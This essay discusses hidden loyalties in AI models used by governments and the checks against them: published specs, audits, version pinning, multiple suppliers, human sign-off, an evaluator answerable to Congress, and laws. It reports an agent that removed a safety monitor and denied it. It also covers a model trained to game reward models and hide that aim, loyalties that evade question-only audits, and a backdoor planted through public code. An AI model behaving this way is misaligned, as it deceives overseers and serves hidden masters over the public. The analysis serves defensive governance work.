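OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules for their models and have placed them in the public domain, so anyone can keep an old copy and compare it with the new one. One reason OpenAI gives for publishing is that a company with written rules has to make its changes explicit. It revised its Model Spec five times between September 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the first of these revisions put the company's fixed rules above its own system messages, where previously the two had equal authority. On paper, an OpenAI employee can no longer override those rules by editing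 a system message.

The revision of 29 October 2026 was harder to follow because OpenAI moved and reworded much of the text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported the main changes the same day, including new guidance on memory and the removal of most rules about style. Mowshowitz published a closer comparison five days later and found that the ranking of OpenAI, its customers and their users, which matters most for loyalty, was essentially unchanged.

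Mowshowitz also pointed out a smaller change that could affect claimants. The model is supposed to control and report the side effects of its actions. Nobody could override that rule before, but users now can. Under the Spec's ranking, a customer's explicit instructions also outweigh a user-level rule, so a ministry might now be able to tell its agents not to report side effects. OpenAI listed the change openly. Mowshowitz relays an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, though he was still sorry to see it.

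OpenAI (2025) committed to telling people when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for instance through system messages, but only in its own consumer products such as ChatGPT. It encourages business customers to do the same but doesn't require it. Its ban on using its models for persecution or "targeted or scaled exclusion" covers every customer, and Mowshowitz found the ban unchanged in 2026. The minister's order to reject one ethnic group would therefore break OpenAI's published rules, but the private ranking of people waiting for appointments might not.

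### What the text cannot show

A company can publish excellent rules for a model that does not follow them. OpenAI's new Spec includes honesty among its five values, but Constantin notes that a week before publishing it, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. They wrote 596 short prompts to test 225 clauses, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. The grader was therefore also the highest-scoring model, although people had checked the grading instructions against their own judgments.

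These results help outsiders see whether OpenAI's models are generally moving towards the text, but they would reveal very little about a secret loyalty. GPT-5.4 Thinking fell short on nearly 80 prompts, and one more failure that favoured a politician would hardly stand out. Guo and Wolfe say the public prompts cover simple, everyday conversations and leave out work with tools, which OpenAI tests separately. A loyal agent in the benefits office could answer all 596 prompts correctly and still lose the minister's complaints.

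Publishing system prompts lets readers spot a line that protects the company's owner, but it has a similar limit, because readers have to trust that the servers use the published prompt and nothing else. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" episode so that people could comment on every change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The prompt in use can also change by accident, as it did when the old instructions behind Grok's praise of Hitler came back.

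### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

An auditor can examine the model itself, and the results depend heavily on how much of it the developer lets the auditor access. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a model a hidden aim and asking four teams to find it.

The trained model's aim was to get high scores from reward models, which score a model's answers during training and often have odd biases. It pursued this aim even in ways its users would not want. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe where chocolate did not belong, because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

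Three of the teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, as a customer can, and did not find it. That team could see strange answers, but a recipe with too much chocolate looks like an ordinary quirk, and the model would not explain it. The other teams could connect the quirks because they could search the training data for documents about reward models and look for related patterns in the model's internal activity.

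Four teams are a small sample, and the model's aim was not loyalty to anyone. The teams also had the advantage of knowing there was something to find, whereas an auditor at the ministry would usually be examining an honest model. But later work points the same way. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected a planted loyalty, while checks of the training data did better.

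The Foundation for American Innovation points out that most outside auditors are in the fourth team's position. Developers have good reasons to keep them there, because anyone who can copy the weights could steal a very expensive product, and the training data may contain trade secrets or private information. Auditors could work on the developer's machines, but the developer would then decide which files they saw. The auditors would at least need the fingerprint of the weights, so that the ministry could check that its model was the one they had examined.

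An audit also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI announced GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and updated it on 16 March, so an auditor who spent a month on the first version would have reported on one that customers no longer used.

### Reasons for thinking defenders can win

Joe Kwon and his co-authors still think the problem can be solved. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a secret loyalty always has a particular beneficiary, which gives investigators somewhere to start. A model that goes wrong by accident could have almost any aim, but one that somebody corrupted should treat one person or organisation differently from similar ones. The paper relies mostly on public scrutiny, market pressure and government to deal with open loyalties, such as those written into a model specification. That may be too hopeful if a popular president demands obedient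 agents and the courts allow it.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) makes the case for the defenders. He counts roughly 25 people, chiefly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, who most warrant a test of whether a model is secretly loyal to them. The count rises to between 500 and 2,000 if it includes every insider who could reach the training systems. Software could test for loyalty to all of them, but the testers would have to deal with false alarms. If each test wrongly accused an honest model 1 percent of the time, testing 25 names would produce at least one false alarm in 22 percent of audits, while testing 2,000 would produce an average of about 20 per audit. The shorter list might also leave out a benefits minister.

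Banerjee also expects that anyone who wants to give a model a secret loyalty will get AI agents to do the technical work, and will have to instruct them in fairly plain language. Investigators could therefore monitor what people write to the agents, which is much easier than understanding everything the agents produce. This would probably catch a careless engineer. But a chief executive might use an unmonitored model, and outsiders would need the company's permission to read any of the messages.

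Banerjee also suggests that after an attack, defenders could copy the attacker's method, study the traces it leaves and look for them elsewhere, although he calls this a weak claim. He thinks catching an attacker once may be enough, since the company can dismiss that person and prosecutors can bring charges. He accepts that this works less well against foreign governments. It would work even less well against a head of state who appoints the prosecutors.

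Finally, Banerjee argues that a person who corrupts one company's model has probably not corrupted its competitors' models, so customers can compare them. He considers defending against deliberate corruption easier than defending against models that develop bad aims by themselves, but he does not call it easy, and he is not confident that the companies have the necessary monitoring in place. For now, the public evidence on detection favours the attacker, at least when auditors can only ask the model questions.

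### Staying on a tested version

A ministry can act before auditors solve these problems. It can insist on version pinning in its contract to protect itself from sudden changes, and compare each new version with the old one on the ministry's own past claims before switching.

In practice, OpenAI has given ChatGPT users varying notice before retiring a model: 90 days for o3, which it retired in August 2026, 30 for GPT-4.5 and only 15 for GPT-4o. When it retired GPT-5.1, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the company gave 30 days' notice in November that it would retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT, less than six months after introducing it there.

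Businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models usually get better terms. Several of these retirements did not affect them, and OpenAI's *Changelog* refers them to a separate page of planned retirements. But no commercial developer keeps every model running forever. If the ministry had 30 days' notice and its tests took six weeks, it would have to use an untested version or none for the last 12 days of testing, when about 17,000 claims would arrive.

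A contract that pins a model's weights would also have to cover its settings, system messages and surrounding software. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings in ChatGPT, and accidentally reduced it at a third. The company corrected the mistake on 4 February and explained this in its release notes. In a benefits office, a change like that could lead to worse decisions on complicated claims even though the weights stayed the same.

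Pinning can also preserve a fault. Later training may weaken or erase a loyalty, and Banerjee thinks an attacker would need to train the model to resist this. A ministry that stays on a corrupted version loses the chance that later training will remove the loyalty. It also misses ordinary repairs, so it needs a way to accept urgent ones early. Pinning also doesn't stop the minister from adding a sentence to the ministry's own instructions to the model.

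### Three suppliers for the same claims

Suppose a ministry buys models from three companies and has each model decide every claim. Suppose also that each model has a 5 percent chance of being secretly loyal to the minister, independently of the others. If the ministry used one supplier, the minister would have a 5 percent chance of controlling the decisions. If the ministry follows the majority of the three models, the minister needs at least two loyal ones, and the chance falls to about 0.7 percent.

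There is now a 14 percent chance that at least one of the models is disloyal to the public. But if only one is, its decisions will differ from those of the other two on the claims it mishandles, and the ministry will have something to investigate. This works only if all three models process the same claims. If each company handled a third of the claims, there would be no other decisions to compare, and the disloyal model could mishandle claims from a third of the claimants unchecked.

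All three companies may have trained on the same corrupted material. IAPS describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by putting malicious text in public code repositories. Other developers can collect text from the same repositories. The overlap would be greater if the three suppliers had all adapted one open-weight model and sold it under different names. A government should ask where a model's weights and training data came from before counting it as independent.

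The government could also pressure all three companies at once. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that during the pandemic, Joe Biden's White House pressed several social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. Biden accused Facebook of "killing people", and officials talked publicly about changing the companies' legal protections. Two courts found that the pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

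The table adds these two possibilities to the example, again with invented figures. In the second row, there is a 2 percent chance that shared data makes every model loyal to the minister. In the third, there is a 10 percent chance that the government gets every company to comply.

| Situation | Minister controls a single supplier's model | Minister controls at least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| Only independent loyalties | 5% | 0.7% |
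| Shared training data as well | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| Political pressure as well, without shared data | 14.5% | 10.7% |

Using three suppliers cuts the risk by six-sevenths in the first case and by only about a quarter in the last. If all three models have the same loyalty, they agree with each other, so comparing them falsely reassures the ministry. Banerjee recognises that one attacker could reach every company. He also thinks it more likely than not that one company will move so far ahead that no other model can check its work.

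Majority voting is also a problem when the order is open, because two models that comply can outvote one that refuses to reject claims from the ethnic group. The minister could also cancel the contract of the company whose model refused, much as the Defense Department turned to other suppliers when Anthropic would not drop its two limits. A better rule would send every disagreement to a human officer. If honest models disagreed on 3 percent of the 10,000 weekly claims, officers would review 300 a week. At 15 minutes each, that is 75 hours of work, or two full-time jobs.

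### People who must agree before the state uses force

A government could require a person's approval for some decisions, even when every model agrees. The case for this is strongest for the use of force, detention and prosecution, because someone can lose their life or freedom through a mistake and because anyone who wants to seize power is likely to need all three. AI agents could still gather evidence and prepare the paperwork.

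Ordinary citizens already fill a post of this kind in American federal law. Prosecutors who want to charge someone with a serious federal crime normally need at least 12 members of a grand jury to agree. In August 2025 a grand jury in Washington declined to indict Sean Dunn, who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer. Prosecutors then brought a lesser charge that didn't require a grand jury, and a trial jury acquitted him. Grand juries seldom refuse to indict, but an administration that replaced all its prosecutors with AI agents would still have to persuade jurors it cannot appoint or dismiss.

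Keeping a human official in a post is a weak check if the official only signs what agents prepare. Suppose agents prepare 2,000 detention orders after a protest. One official who spends 30 seconds on each could sign them all in less than 17 hours. If the law limited each official to 20 a day, the government would need 100 officials to detain everyone in a day. If each had the 3 percent chance of refusing from the earlier example and decided independently, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one refused. Even if none did, at least 100 people would know about the plan.

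Those officials also need facts that do not come from the agents. An honest magistrate may sign an unjust order if a disloyal agent wrote the file and left out the witness who saw the suspect elsewhere. The magistrate could question the detained suspect directly, which is slow but gives the suspect a chance to mention the witness.

The benefits ministry could use the same idea for rejections. If its agents proposed rejecting 2,000 claims a week and each officer could properly review 40, it would need 50 officers, far fewer than 10,000. The officers might well notice if nearly all the rejected claimants belonged to one ethnic group, but they would miss a complaint misfiled by an agent, since nobody would send it to them.

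### An evaluator that answers to Congress

Auditors and retained officials are a weaker check if they all report to the person whose power they are meant to limit. IAPS recommends that US intelligence agencies help test AI companies' security, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance, that the Department of Homeland Security run a centre for sharing warnings, and that government research agencies pay for better detection. It considers all existing defences underdeveloped and doubts that the market alone will improve them.

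All of these bodies belong to the executive branch. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks such agencies have every reason to check models for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but no such incentive to check for loyalty to the executive itself. Since the companies depend on the same government for business, an evaluator with enough access to check a model may also be well placed to influence it.

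The Foundation therefore wants Congress to give the job to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, or to create a similarly independent body. The evaluator would have legal authority to test both the models that agencies use and the ordinary commercial versions. It would check whether the models put the law and the Constitution above any official, then report to Congress and publish what it could. The Foundation also argues that companies might welcome this, because a company under pressure to insert a loyalty could truthfully reply that the evaluator would find it.

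That reply would be truthful only if the evaluator could examine weights and training data, given what happened to the fourth team in the Marks experiment. Congress would have to write this access into the law, including for classified models, and pay for people who know how to use it. The evaluator would also be only partly independent of the president. The president nominates the head of the GAO, though for a single 15-year term that outlasts any presidency. If the president's party controlled Congress, its leaders might ignore an awkward report. Publishing the results, or at least giving them to the minority party, would make the report harder to ignore.

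Congress may take years to act. The Foundation suggests that, in the meantime, researchers and non-profit groups start testing commercial models, which congressional offices already use for research and drafting. These testers would mostly be limited to asking the models questions, so they might miss a well-hidden loyalty. But if companies became used to outside tests, a later decision to keep testers out would attract attention.

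### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly deal with catastrophes and barely address whom a model serves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. The report covers topics such as the model's intended uses and the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks. A developer could comply in full without disclosing that an update had changed whose instructions the model puts first.

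The Act also makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. An unauthorised change to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If the engineer from the earlier example taught the ministry's agents to lose complaints, the company would probably have nothing to report. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but is not due to apply until 1 January 2027. State AI laws may not last, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

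The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation up to date and give information to companies that build on those models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These incidents can include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so rejecting claims because of ethnicity would seem to qualify, even if nobody was physically hurt.

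The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, so its experts could inspect the model as well as ask questions about it. A minister in a member state does not control the Commission, which makes it roughly the kind of outside evaluator the Foundation wants in that minister's case. The Act does not cover AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, which include some of the most dangerous uses.

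The EU's stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems cover those that decide who receives public benefits. The rules require records and human oversight, and a provider that substantially changes a system must assess it again. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

These duties do little against a secret that only a few employees know, so the law also has to protect people who report it. California's Act protects employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, if they report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who found that a model's hidden loyalty only made it lose complaints might not be covered. The state's older whistleblower law could still help, since it protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation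 of any law. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers nationwide.

A legislature could close the main gap with a short rule requiring developers and government customers to publish any change to the ranking of a model's principals, or to its duty to refuse unlawful orders, before the change takes effect. Someone planning to give a model a secret loyalty would ignore the rule, but an employee who found out could report a clear breach of the law without having to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

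The checks in the table work best together, because most of them cover only one or two of the three cases.

| Check | Open change of policy | Unlawful order | Hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Good if the developer made the change | Shows whether the model should refuse | Does not show it |
| Published system prompt | Good if the servers really use it | Good if the order is in the prompt | Catches only a loyalty written there |
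| Audit by questioning alone | Good | Fair; auditors can try out such orders | Poor |
| Audit with weights and training data | Good | Fair, for the same reason | Better, but unproven against a careful attacker |
| Version pinning and notice | Gives time to object to the developer's changes | No help if the customer gives the order | Delays a new loyalty but can preserve an old one |
| Three suppliers checking the same work | Little help; all three receive the new policy | Fair if one refusal sends the case to a person | Good unless they share data or pressure |
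| People in posts that authorise force | They see changes that reach them | Good if they are numerous and have time to decide | Fair if they have their own sources of facts |
| Evaluator answerable to Congress | Good | Good if Congress acts on its reports | Depends on its access |
| Legal duties to report changes | Weak today; few cover loyalty | Weak, though EU incident rules may apply | Weak; the people responsible will not report it |
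| Whistleblower protection | Seldom needed | Good if the employee knows of the order | Often the best chance, if anyone knows |
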